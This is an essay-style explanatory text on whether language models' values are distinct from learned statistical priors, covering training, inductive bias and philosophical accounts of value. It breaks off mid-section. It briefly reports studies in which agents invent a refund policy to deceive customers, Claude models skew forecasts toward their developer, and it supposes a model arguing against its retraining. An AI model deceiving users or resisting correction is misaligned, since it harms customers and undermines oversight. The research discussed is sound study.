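# Is there a principled difference between an AI model's values and its learned statistical priors?

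## Trained models and the question of whether they have values

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers first fit it to a very large body of human writing, then train it further until it answers questions, writes code and turns down some requests. People who build and study these models often describe them as having values, saying for example that a model cares about honesty or prefers one outcome to another. A plainer description of the same behaviour is that training has left the model with statistical expectations about which words follow which, and these expectations make an honest answer probable. Statisticians call an expectation held before seeing the evidence a prior, and researchers use the word more loosely for several features of language models.

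Whether a trained model's values differ from its priors matters in practice, because a developer who wants an honest assistant has to decide what to specify as the aim of training and what to measure afterwards. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Claude's developer Anthropic, note more broadly in *The Persona Selection Model* that the right approach to building a safe assistant depends on whether it is an inflexible program, an alien mind or something like a digital human.

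### Predicting the next token

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of 50,000 to 200,000 entries. Given a starting text (the prompt), the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. These probabilities are its output distribution. In an example from *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), the prompt is "The study found that", and a model might give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men", 3% to "students" and smaller amounts to thousands of other tokens. Other prompts have fewer likely continuations. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses "The president of the united states in 2006 was", after which one would expect a good model to put most of its probability on "George".

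Pretraining, the first phase, sets these probabilities. At each position in each document, the training program looks up the token that really came next and computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. For a text of T tokens the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position t and θ stands for the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half adds about 0.69 to the loss; a token at one in a hundred adds about 4.6. The program changes the parameters slightly to bring the loss down, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Where the same context recurs many times, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies with which each continuation followed. Most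 contexts of any length occur only once, though. There the model has to generalise from similar ones, and the result depends on its inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learner favour one generalisation over others that fit the data equally well.

A base model is trained only to predict text, much of it written by humans. Marks and colleagues gave a Claude base model the opening of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. The model continued the story with David facing a dilemma and then writing a lukewarm reference. They argue that the model had to represent what each character believes and wants in order to write this. So a base model represents values at least as facts about the people in its texts, which it predicts as it does other facts.

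To produce text from a model's output distribution, a decoding procedure selects one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a length limit. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which gives repetitive text and the same text for the same prompt. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature adjusts those probabilities by raising each one to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescaling the results so that they add up to one. At τ = 1 the probabilities don't change, and the ratio of Barolo's "participants" to "women" stays at 4 to 3. The ratio becomes 16 to 9 at τ = 0.5 and about 1.15 to 1 at τ = 2. Two other settings, top-k and top-p, drop the least probable tokens before the draw.

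A habit in a model's answers can come from the model or from the sampling procedure. Ansari (2026) points out in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* that a model defines exactly one distribution for a fixed prompt. A tally of sampled answers reflects both this distribution and any changes the sampling settings made to it. Ansari therefore computes the probability of each possible answer directly, at temperature 1 with no truncation, and calls the result the "model prior".

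### From base model to assistant

Lambert gives the president prompt to Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B. The model first outputs the correct name, "George W. Bush", but then goes on to produce text about the governor of Florida, Senator John McCain, an executive order, a deadline under an internet gambling law and the weekday on which 2009 began, along with a stray search phrase. It has continued the prompt as if it were the start of a web page.

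A developer can get a rudimentary assistant out of such a model without further training. As Marks and colleagues describe, the developer formats the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", perhaps after several sample conversations in which the Assistant is helpful, and lets the model write the Assistant's next turn. The model is still only predicting text, but a helpful reply is now the most probable continuation.

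Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. The loss is the same as in pretraining, but the data consist of instructions paired with good responses. The president question, for example, might be paired with just one sentence naming Bush. After training on many thousands of pairs, the model answers in this form by default.

Fine-tuning on examples shows the model how to reply but gives it little information about which of two acceptable replies is better. Preference training supplies that information. Annotators might compare a reply that gives only Bush's name with one that adds the dates of his terms, and mark the one they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns from many such comparisons to give any reply a score that estimates how well people would like it. During reinforcement learning, the assistant model writes several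 replies to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the assistant's parameters to make the tokens in high-scoring replies more probable. Because the reward model is an imperfect substitute for human judgement, developers commonly keep the assistant close to a saved earlier copy of itself, the reference model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A simpler method, direct preference optimisation, omits the reward model and adjusts the assistant directly from the comparisons. For questions with checkable answers, a simple program can score the replies, for example by giving a point to any reply that names Bush.

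Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI post-trained from the same Llama base, answers the president prompt in two sentences, one stating that Bush was president in 2006 and the other giving the dates of his two terms. Both models give the correct president, but post-training changed the text that comes after that answer.

It also introduced the term "policy", which researchers in reinforcement learning use for the rule by which a system chooses its actions. Lambert defines a language model's policy as a probability distribution over possible completions given a prompt. This is the same kind of mathematical object that the base model had, although the word "policy" suggests an agent with aims.

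Researchers disagree about how much post-training adds. According to the "superficial alignment hypothesis", from a 2023 paper on the model LIMA, a model learns almost all its knowledge and ability in pretraining, and post-training only teaches it which format to use with users. Lambert disagrees, because base models trained on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning start to write out long chains of reasoning and then score higher on a range of reasoning tests. He accepts that light post-training mostly draws out what a base model already contains, but heavier post-training is growing. DeepSeek R1, an early reasoning model, used about 147,000 hours of processor time for reinforcement learning and 2.8 million for pretraining, and developers have since increased the share spent on reinforcement learning. If post-training only selects from what a model has already learned, an assistant's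 values (supposing it has any) were already in the pretraining text, in people like Linda and David. If post-training adds something, some of those values may come from how the model's answers were scored.

### Two descriptions of the same behaviour

On the deflationary view, describing a model's values adds nothing to describing its priors. Every reply comes from a distribution that pretraining fitted to human text and post-training reshaped. Someone who knew the training frequencies and the model's inductive bias could in principle predict all of it, so calling some of the regularities "values" labels them without explaining them. A related position, which Lederman and Mahowald (2024) call bibliotechnism in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, goes further and holds that models transmit what people have written and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. They build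 it on the psychologist Alison Gopnik's comparison of language models to libraries and printing presses. Evidence that models' preferences are unstable gives the deflationary view some support. Experiments in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) showed that the preferences models express shift substantially with the setting in which a company deploys them, and far more than they shift with paraphrase, the order of options or temperature. The paper concludes that a model has a "family of stances" that vary with context rather than a single fixed system.

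The rival view holds that some models have values that help explain their behaviour. A value, provisionally, is a standing evaluative state or disposition that guides choice across situations, and an account in terms of training frequencies would miss it. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) defend a view of this kind. They report that a large model's choices among hundreds of described outcomes are consistent enough for one numerical ranking to reproduce most of them, and they take this to go beyond "simply parroting training biases". Interpretationism, a philosophical position that Lederman and Mahowald set against bibliotechnism, can also support the rival view. It holds that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. The system need not be conscious or have a distinct internal part for each desire.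 Marks and colleagues consider it "fraught" to ascribe values to the network itself, but sensible to ascribe them to the Assistant, the character whose lines the network writes, just as a reader ascribes them to David.

Many researchers use "values" more loosely. *Value Leakage* (2026) uses it to mean preferences that reflect "non-arbitrary general principles", and does not claim that a model pursues them outside the tests. Both sides could accept that usage.

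Two people could agree about every reply a model has ever given and still disagree about whether to call its tendencies "values" or "statistical priors". Their disagreement would then be about vocabulary, like a choice between "policy" and "output distribution". The difference is principled only if the two descriptions predict different results under some intervention, in which someone deliberately changes one factor and holds the rest fixed.

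*Value Leakage* reports that Claude models, when asked how likely the AI bubble is to pop, give lower probabilities if the user mentions a possible investment in Anthropic, their developer, than if the investment is in OpenAI. The models may favour Anthropic and adjust the forecast in its favour, or the name "Anthropic" may have hopeful associations from training that make the forecast more optimistic. Swapping the company names cannot distinguish a value from a learned association here, because both explanations predict the result. A version in which the user mentions Anthropic with no money at stake might distinguish them. The effect should persist if it comes from associations, but shrink if the model is steering money towards Anthropic, because the forecast would no longer influence an investment.

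A determined deflationist could still reply that human texts include many people who distort their forecasts when money is at stake but not otherwise, so a good enough predictor would learn that pattern too. This reply has some force. But if "prior" covers any pattern a model could have learned, the deflationary view is compatible with every result and yields no predictions of its own. Both sides therefore need to commit to their predictions before the experiment.

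Researchers can also intervene on the training data. Lederman and Mahowald offer a rough test of whether features of the data carry over into the output. They ask whether a model trained on data with some property would reliably produce text with that property, and whether one trained on data without it would not. A disposition that passes this test came from the data, but the test does not show how the disposition now works inside the model.

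### Three cases

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, repeatedly asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for a random whole number between 1 and 100, and usually got 42. When they told it not to pick 42, its most common answer became 37. Yet the same model can describe quite accurately a probability distribution that it fails to reproduce when sampling one answer at a time.

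"Prior" seems the better word here, since nothing suggests that the model would give anything up for the sake of 42. But the prior can't simply be left over from pretraining, because Ansari found that base models spread their choices more evenly than the assistants made from them. "Value" may also describe part of this behavior. The psychologists Kubovy and Psotka conjectured that people asked to name a number choose one that looks spontaneous, which rules out the endpoints of the range, and assistant models avoid the endpoints too. If a model is aiming for numbers that look random, that aim could be a value even if its preference for 42 is a prior.

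Mazeika and colleagues show a model two short descriptions, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and ask, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The model may reply only with A or B. They present each pair in both orders and sample several replies to detect any tendency to favor the letter A. If the model picks the same outcome nearly every time, that tendency can't explain its choices.

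A model that consistently chooses parrots over property law may be expressing a value, but there are other possible explanations. Its training text may contain warmer descriptions of parrots than of property law, and the model may be completing the exchange as most writers would. It may also be playing a character who likes parrots. Repeating the same choice cannot show which explanation is correct.

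*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests models as customer-service agents. In one case, the records show that the company owes a customer a refund to the original payment card. The agent's private instructions give it a business reason to keep the money in the company but don't mention lying. A neutral question beforehand checks that the model knows what the company owes, so a later false statement is unlikely to come from ignorance. Some models make up a policy to put the customer off. The relevant case here is the model that tells the customer the truth despite the business reason not to.

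Of the three, this looks most like a value, since the model stays truthful despite a reason not to. But post-training may equally have rewarded truthful replies so often that they remain the most probable ones even under commercial pressure. When the experimenters explicitly ordered the models to deny the refund and invent an explanation, most lied far more than they had under the incentive alone. Perhaps those models value honesty but value obedience more, or perhaps the order just makes a false reply the more probable continuation.

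Some have also taken stability under small disturbances as a sign of something deeper than habit. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) asked models what to recommend in dilemmas where honesty means losing something, such as missing out on a raise by admitting that a teammate did the work your manager has just praised. Recommendations to be honest mostly survived when the researchers reworded the dilemma, sampled a new reply or added random noise to the model's internal activity, while recommendations to deceive flipped much more often. However, the models were giving advice rather than lying to anyone themselves, and they recommended honesty less often as the potential loss grew. A prior can also be just as persistent. In the experiments of Jang and colleagues, a model collapsed onto a single answer, 42, and kept giving it despite changes of temperature and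 a series of corrective prompts, yet few people would say that the model values that number.

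## Four meanings of a model's statistical prior

Researchers use the word "prior" in at least four senses, and the claim that a model's tendencies are "just its priors" means something different in each. A prior can be how often a pattern occurs in the training data (training frequency), the learner's inductive bias, the output distribution that post-training starts from (the reference distribution), or the model's representation of how likely something is (represented probability).

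A small example can separate the four meanings. A developer trains a base model on 1,000 short stories set in cafés. In each story, one speaker orders a hot drink, choosing tea in 700 stories and coffee in the other 300. The developer then gives the model the opening of a new story, in which a passenger on a night train has to choose between tea and coffee. None of the training stories mentions a train. What is the model's prior that the passenger chooses tea?

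### Training frequency

The training frequency of an outcome y in a context c is the number of times y occurs in that context in the training data, divided by the number of times the context occurs:

$$\hat{p}(y \mid c) = \frac{N(c, y)}{N(c)}$$

A researcher can measure this frequency by searching the corpus and counting, without running a model. Tea accounts for 700 of the 1,000 drink orders, or 70%. None of those orders were placed on trains, so the frequency of tea among train orders is undefined. The 70% applies to the train passenger only if someone decides to treat trains and cafés as the same context.

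This problem arises constantly with real corpora. The answer to how often people in the training text tell the truth when doing so harms them depends on which passages count as examples, whether a lie that the narrator condemns counts the same as one the narrator admires, and whether a page copied onto a hundred websites counts once or a hundred times. There may be no examples to count for situations unlike anything in the corpus, which are often the ones where people most want to know what a model values.

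### Why every learner needs an inductive bias

The model has to generalise to get from cafés to trains, and the stories don't determine how. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias in 1980 as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", other than strict consistency with the examples. This is a standard definition, and Gordon and desJardins quote it in their survey of the subject. Bias in this sense doesn't imply prejudice or error.

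A learner with no bias could not predict anything about cases it has not seen. Suppose that every case has the label 0 or 1, and that the learner treats all complete labellings that agree with its training examples as equally likely. Half of those labellings give any unseen case a 0 and half give it a 1, so the learner assigns each label a probability of 50%, however many examples it has had.

Wolpert (1996) proved a more general result, known as a no-free-lunch theorem, in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*. Loosely, given any two learning algorithms, each makes fewer errors than the other on unseen cases for equally many possible targets. This holds even if one algorithm is cross-validation, which picks whichever method did best on held-out examples, and the other is "anti-cross-validation", which picks the worst. With two labels, every learner classifies exactly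 50% of unseen cases correctly on average across all possible problems.

That average gives every possible problem equal weight, and Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that this is completely unlike the real world. They measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. At most one in 512 strings of a given length has a program ten or more bits shorter than itself, so the average is almost entirely over patternless data, from which no one could learn. Real data sets compress well, and a learner biased towards simple patterns can do well on many of them.

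Some biases can therefore still be better than others in practice. But the theorem does mean that training frequencies alone can't explain how a model behaves in a new situation, because another learner could fit the same frequencies and do the opposite there.

### Bayes' rule over hypotheses

Bayes' rule gives the role of the bias an exact form. For a hypothesis h and data D,

$$P(h \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(D)}$$

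Here P(h) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the data. P(D | h), the likelihood, is the probability that the hypothesis gives to the data, and P(D) is the total probability of the data over all hypotheses. The result, P(h | D), is the posterior. When comparing two hypotheses, P(D) cancels:

$$\frac{P(h_1 \mid D)}{P(h_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid h_1)}{P(D \mid h_2)} \times \frac{P(h_1)}{P(h_2)}$$

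Two rules can fit the café stories equally well. Under the first, people choose tea at the observed rate everywhere. Under the second, they choose it at that rate in cafés but split evenly in any other setting. Each story in the corpus is equally probable under both rules, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the data leave the priors unchanged. A learner that starts out 80% confident in the first rule will still be 80% confident in it after a billion stories.

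This 80% is the learner's inductive bias. It is the probability of a rule, not of a drink, so it gives a prediction about the passenger only when combined with the corpus: 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50% = 66%. A learner with the two weights reversed would predict 54% from the same stories.

*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) explains that Bayesian comparison favours simpler hypotheses even when P(h) has no bias towards them. A flexible hypothesis spreads its probability over many possible data sets, so it gives less to the one observed. Suppose one hypothesis allows only the sequence tea, tea, tea, and another treats all eight sequences of three drinks as equally likely. If each starts with a probability of 1/2, observing three teas raises the first to 8/9. The book therefore treats Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, as the inductive bias of Bayesian model comparison.

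### The bias of neural networks towards simple functions

A neural network contains no list of hypotheses with a weight beside each. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, measure the nearest equivalent. They treat a function f as a complete table of the network's output for each input. Since training starts from random parameters, they define the prior of f as the probability that a random draw of parameters produces it:

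$$P(f) = \int \mathbb{1}[\mathcal{N}(\theta) = f]\; P_{\text{par}}(\theta)\, d\theta$$

The bracketed term is 1 if the network with parameters θ computes f and 0 if it doesn't; $P_{\text{par}}$ is the distribution from which the parameters come. The inputs in their main experiment were strings of seven bits, which makes 128 inputs and 2<sup>128</sup> possible functions. Over 100 million random draws, P(f) fell roughly exponentially as the function became more complex. (Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so they used a measure based on how far the table compresses.)

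They then changed the bias while keeping the task the same. For one kind of network, drawing the starting parameters from a wider distribution weakens the bias towards simplicity. They trained strongly and weakly biased versions on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that chose among these at random did no better than chance. The weakly biased network made many more errors than the strongly biased one on simple targets, and both did badly on very complex ones. Even the weakly biased network gave the simplest functions about 10<sup>25</sup> times the average probability, but there are so many more complex functions that it usually found one of those instead.

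In practice, though, developers train networks by gradient descent, not by drawing random parameters until some fit the data. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested how much this difference matters. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) adjusts the parameters in small steps, each computed from a few examples. For a fixed training set, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks from different random starts and counted how often each function emerged. They compared these counts with estimates of the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability of getting each function by drawing parameters at random and keeping only the draws that fit. The two matched closely for several network designs, on data that included images and film reviews, with smaller differences that depended on the training settings.

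In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) found that the training algorithm matters more when data are scarce. They estimated how well a typical network classifies new images if it fits its training images perfectly but was found without using gradients. With 30 handwritten digits as training data, such a network classified 28.5% of new digits correctly, against 58.7% for one trained by gradient descent. With 600 digits, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%. The gap generally shrank as the training data grew, across three network designs and two sets of images. These networks were small and each weight could take only two values, so the size of the gap may not carry over to ordinary networks. But a network's inductive bias evidently depends on its training method as well as its design.

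The evidence for language models is less direct. Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from arithmetic formulas and found that the probability OpenAI's GPT-3 gave to a sequence fell exponentially with the complexity of its formula. This pattern might reflect how often such sequences appeared in GPT-3's training text, so the researchers also sampled ten-symbol sequences from untrained copies of its predecessor, GPT-2, with random parameters. Simple sequences were again exponentially more likely, and pretraining strengthened the tendency. The untrained copies also repeated themselves, which suggests that repetitive training text is not the only reason language models do so.

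Other experiments train different kinds of model on the same data. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) compares transformers, the design behind current language models, with LSTMs, an older design. Both were trained on a mixture of two kinds of sequence, one in which each symbol depends on the symbol before it and one in which it depends on the three before it. Given a new sequence, the LSTMs needed far more capacity than the transformers to identify its kind consistently.

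Teney, Jiang and colleagues made a much smaller change in *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026). They trained more than 6,000 small transformers, replacing some of their fixed mathematical functions with adjustable curves. They tuned the curves on one data set, froze them, and trained new models with them, carrying over just 128 numbers. Curves tuned on a data set improved learning on that data set in all seven cases, but curves tuned on mathematics made models worse than standard ones at language and code. The study measured how well models learned, not which of two equally good generalisations they learned. The new bias is also not entirely separate from data, since its 128 numbers came from earlier training.

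Simplicity doesn't fully explain what large models learn. Mingard and colleagues, who tested the seven-bit functions, expect that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from other biases that arise during training. A preference for simplicity can also hurt learning. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes research in which transformers had such a strong simplicity bias that they failed to learn from specially constructed noisy data. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) notes that the preference has no justification from first principles. And no one in these experiments measured whether "tell the truth" is a simpler function for a language model than "tell the truth when someone might check". Until someone does, we can't infer much about a model's values from a general preference for simplicity.

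### The reference distribution

Before post-training, the base model assigns a probability to every possible reply y to a prompt x. This is the reference distribution, written π<sub>ref</sub>(y | x). If the base model has learned exactly what its corpus and inductive bias imply, it assigns a 66% probability to the passenger choosing "tea".

This is the easiest of the four priors to measure in a real model. Anyone with a saved copy of the model can run the prompt and read off the probabilities, as Ansari did with random numbers. The probability of a longer reply is found by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. The result depends on the prompt. A base model may respond differently to "She asked for a cup of" than to a questionnaire about drinks, and after the first prompt it will put some probability on "soup".

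To measure how far post-training has moved a model's policy π from this starting point, researchers commonly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

It is zero if nothing has changed. If post-training raises tea from 66% to 90%, it is about 0.16. Developers often subtract a multiple of this quantity from the reward to keep an assistant close to its reference model. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) count training with such a penalty as one way to condition the pretrained distribution, much as a prompt does. They are unsure how well this description applies to models trained on human feedback.

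The choice of reference copy matters because developers may start reinforcement learning from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning. A comparison with that copy doesn't show what the fine-tuning changed, so a habit learned from a few thousand example conversations could seem to come from pretraining.

### Represented probability

A model may also have an estimate of what the passenger will do, which may differ from the probability it assigns to the word "tea". Hubinger and colleagues compare a language model's training data to the output of a camera. The data contains only what people wrote down and someone then collected and filtered, so a good predictor has to model both the world and the process that turns it into text.

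Suppose the corpus came with a note explaining that a tea company had selected the stories. A model that used the note might assign only a 45% probability to a real passenger choosing tea. It could still assign 66% to "tea" as the next word, because the story it is continuing belongs to the company's collection.

Researchers can measure a represented probability by asking the model for it, directly or through a choice between bets, or by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the estimate from the model's internal activity. Neither method is fully reliable, because the stated number is an output that post-training may have shaped, and a probe can pick up information that the model never uses. Researchers also can't infer the estimate from a tally of samples, because models sometimes describe a distribution well but sample from it badly.

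The model may also contain no estimate. Hubinger and colleagues think current models are plausibly predictors of the world, but they list several alternatives, including that a language model is a loose collection of heuristics. Such a model could write "tea" without representing anything about passengers.

The night train example has four priors: 70% of the orders in the corpus, 80% on the rule that people behave alike everywhere, 66% on the next word, and 45% on a real passenger. Adding 1,000 café stories in which everyone orders coffee would cut the 70% to 35% and the 66% to 38%. The 80% would not change, because the new stories fit both rules equally well. The effect on the 45% would depend on what the model inferred about the new stories' origin.

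### Which priors evidence can revise

A Bayesian prior works like a belief. It is about something, it can be more or less accurate, and new evidence should change it. Suppose the prompt adds that ten other passengers have already ordered, and eight of them chose coffee. That result is about 30 times more probable if passengers split evenly than if 70% of them prefer tea. A Bayesian reasoner who had put 80% on the 70%-tea rule would drop to about 12%, and would lower the probability that the next passenger chooses tea from 66% to 52%.

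An inductive bias doesn't require anything of this kind. Mingard and colleagues had to draw millions of sets of parameters to estimate P(f), because it describes the whole range of networks that a design could produce. Any single network has one set of parameters and no record of the others. It doesn't need to represent the claim that simple functions are more probable, just as a bicycle with a bent fork pulls to the left without representing anything about the road. Evidence can't refute such a bias. Training changes what that network computes, but a new network of the same design starts with the same bias.

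Both can still apply to the same model. The transformers in *In-Context Occam's Razor* adapted to each new sequence with their parameters fixed, which from the outside looks like a reasoner revising a hypothesis. This similarity in behaviour doesn't establish whether they represent a prior over hypotheses internally or only behave as if they did.

Training frequency is a fact about a data set, and a model may or may not represent it. The reference distribution stays fixed in a saved copy of the model. Post-training moves the policy away from that distribution, and can do so without giving the model evidence. If raters reward the model for writing "tea", it writes "tea" more often, but the reward is not evidence of what passengers drink.

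### Four deflationary claims

The statement that a model's honesty is "just its priors" can accordingly mean four things, and they aren't equally plausible.

If "prior" means training frequency, the claim is that the model tells the truth as often as its training text does in similar circumstances. This is the weakest version, because it doesn't predict what the model will do in circumstances unlike any in the corpus, and it can't explain the regularities that Goldblum and colleagues found in models that had not been trained on any text. A deflationist can strengthen it by counting post-training examples and rewards as data, but the no-free-lunch argument also applies to the larger data set.

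If the prior also includes inductive bias, it is very hard to deny that a model's honesty comes from its prior. A model's parameters result from its design, training data, training procedure and some random numbers, so these together account for its honesty. They would also account for it if training had produced a model that valued honesty. The claim is only about where the honesty came from, so it doesn't show that honesty isn't one of the model's values.

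If "prior" means the reference distribution, the claim is that the honest reply was already probable before post-training, and researchers can check this case by case. A claim of this kind holds for Llama's correct answer about the president, for example, but not for the assistants' tendency to favor 42, so there is no reason to expect the same result for all of a model's tendencies.

The version based on represented probability is the most interesting because it directly opposes the idea that models have evaluative states. It holds that a model answers honestly because it estimates that an assistant in its position probably would, and that no further state favours honesty. If this is right, a model should give honest replies less often in a setting where it comes to expect that assistants usually lie. If a check confirmed that the estimate had changed but honest replies stayed just as common,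 something other than the estimate would have to be keeping the model honest.

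## Values as dispositions and as patterns an interpreter finds

If something other than an estimate keeps a model honest, the simplest candidate is a disposition, a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. Glass is fragile because it would break if it fell, even if it never does. On the simplest dispositional account, valuing honesty is just tending to be honest when lying is an option.

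This is easy to apply to a machine, but it fits people badly. Smith, Lewis and Johnston (1989) discuss richer accounts in the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value*. Smith quotes Michael Stocker's observation that tiredness, illness, apathy or despair can leave people with no desire for something they still clearly see is good. A depressed man may value his friends as much as ever even though he has stopped returning their calls. People can also have a strong tendency toward something they don't value, as in Lewis's example of an addict who craves a drug and hates the craving.

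Lewis's paper, republished online in 2009, starts from the formula that values are exactly those things that people would tend to value if conditions were ideal. Lewis then has to say what valuing is, and his answer is that it is desiring to desire. The addict desires the drug but doesn't desire to desire it, so he doesn't value it. (The ideal conditions are those in which we imagine the thing as fully and vividly as we can.)

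A model that valued honesty in Lewis's sense would have to give honest replies and also favour its own tendency to give them, perhaps by arguing against retraining that would weaken it. A deflationist can answer that such an argument is one more probable piece of text, so we would still have to ask whether the model's support for its own honesty reflects a value or a statistical prior. Lewis's account may also be too strict. A dog that guards its puppies presumably has no desires about its desires, yet many people would say it values its puppies.

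The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's account is less strict about levels and counts more kinds of disposition. Someone who wants a beer is disposed to go to the fridge, to feel disappointed if there is none, and to plan a trip to the shop. A person has the attitude if they fit this profile well enough. Schwitzgebel calls the view superficialist because what lies underneath matters only through the dispositions it supports. If a person fits only part of a profile, there may be no clear answer about whether they have the attitude. Models could easily be such a case, since they might show the choices and the planning without anything like the disappointment.

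Judging and acting are separate parts of the profile. Smith distinguishes recognising a norm from embracing it, drawing on Philippa Foot's comparison of morality with etiquette, in which someone knows that a letter written in the third person calls for a reply in the third person but doesn't care. Yuan and colleagues found that models usually recommend honesty, which shows that the models recognise the norm. To show that a model embraces it, researchers would have to observe whether the model lies when the choice is its own.

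### Reading desires from behaviour

Interpretationists, whose view Lederman and Mahowald set against bibliotechnism, attribute desires by looking at a system's behaviour as a whole rather than one tendency at a time. The best known are Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) treats interpretationism as a close relative of dispositionalism, at least where the dispositions concern action. A dispositionalist checks whether a system's dispositions, taken together, are those of a being that acts on its beliefs to satisfy its desires, while an interpretationist asks whether its behaviour makes sense as rational given some beliefs and desires.

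An interpreter has to consider a system's beliefs to identify its desires, because the same act can serve different desires. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) gives a common version of the rule for attributing desires. Roughly, a system desires something when it acts in a way that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true. Someone who walks to a closed bakery, believing it is open, wants bread, because the trip would have got them bread if they had been right.

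*AI Wellbeing* applies these ideas to the language agents of Park and colleagues, simulated characters that store their memories as sentences and use a language model to decide what to do. One agent's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. A single invitation would be weak evidence that the agent wants a party. The evidence would be stronger if the agent also decorated a room and invited someone else when a guest declined, because one desire would explain several acts that have little else in common.

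Davidson's interpreter has only behaviour as evidence. Chalmers explains that Lewis's interpreter instead starts from all the physical facts about a person and works out what that person believes and desires. Philosophers have mostly moved from Davidson's version towards Lewis's. Dennett's version still relies on behaviour, but it includes a test of whether the pattern an interpreter finds is really there.

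*Real Patterns* (Dennett 1991) shows six rectangles of 900 dots. One program made them all by alternating ten black dots with ten white dots to form a row of bars, then adding varying amounts of random noise. Sending a rectangle dot by dot takes 900 bits. A sender can often use fewer bits by giving the rule for the bars and then listing the exceptions. In an efficient code, the exceptions take about 73 bits if 1% of the dots break the rule and 730 bits if 25% do. At 50%, they take all 900 bits, so the rule saves no bits. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

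The same data can contain more than one real pattern. Dennett imagines two people who both get rich betting on the next dot. Jones uses a simple rule and allows for many errors, while Brown uses a complicated rule that also predicts some of what Jones treats as noise. So an interpretationist can accept that descriptions in terms of priors and in terms of values both fit a model and are both useful.

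Dennett extends his argument from patterns of dots to desires using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by one fixed rule. A cell stays as it is if exactly two of its eight neighbours are on, comes on if exactly three are, and otherwise goes off. An arrangement of around 10<sup>13</sup> cells could in principle work as a computer and play chess against itself. Anyone who knew the rule and the starting position could calculate every later state, cell by cell. Someone who realised that the arrangement was a chess player trying to win could predict its next move in moments, though they would sometimes be wrong because it might play badly.

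This is a good reply to part of the deflationary view. The rule of the Game of Life predicts everything that happens in the game, as training frequencies and inductive bias are supposed to do for a model, yet it would be odd to conclude that describing a pattern in the game as a chess player adds nothing. But the reply only works against rival descriptions at the level of cells or parameters. "The model writes what a typical assistant would write" is also a short description, and it refers to neither parameters nor desires. An interpretationist has to show that attributing values to the model predicts its behavior better than this description does.

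Jerry Fodor held that beliefs and desires are real only if the pattern an interpreter finds in behavior also appears, more cleanly, in structures in the brain. Dennett replies that an orderly pattern can emerge from many small causes, none of which contains it. If he is right, failing to find a separate component for honesty in a model would not show that the model lacks that value.

### Quasi-desires

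Most philosophers don't accept that interpretable behaviour is enough for real beliefs and desires. David Chalmers has proposed quasi-interpretivism, which keeps the interpretationists' method without their theory. On this view, a system has a quasi-belief if it is "behaviorally interpretable" as having the belief under an appropriate interpretation scheme, and quasi-desires work the same way (quoted in Congdon 2025, *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*). Interpretationists offer this as an account of what desire is, whereas Chalmers only uses it to define "quasi-desire" and leaves open whether a quasi-desire is also a desire.

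Chalmers concedes that even simple systems can have quasi-desires. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map has a quasi-desire to cover the floor. Congdon objects that even ELIZA, a very basic early chatbot, would quasi-desire to know more about the person typing, and that someone eventually has to decide whether a model has real desires.

That may be so for questions about consciousness or moral status, but it is less pressing here. If researchers can use a model's quasi-values to predict something that they can't predict from its priors, the distinction is useful, and they can test this without settling what a real desire is. A bigger problem is how easily the concept applies, because if everything has quasi-values, the concept can't help distinguish values from priors.

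### The triviality objection

Suppose someone accepts three premises:

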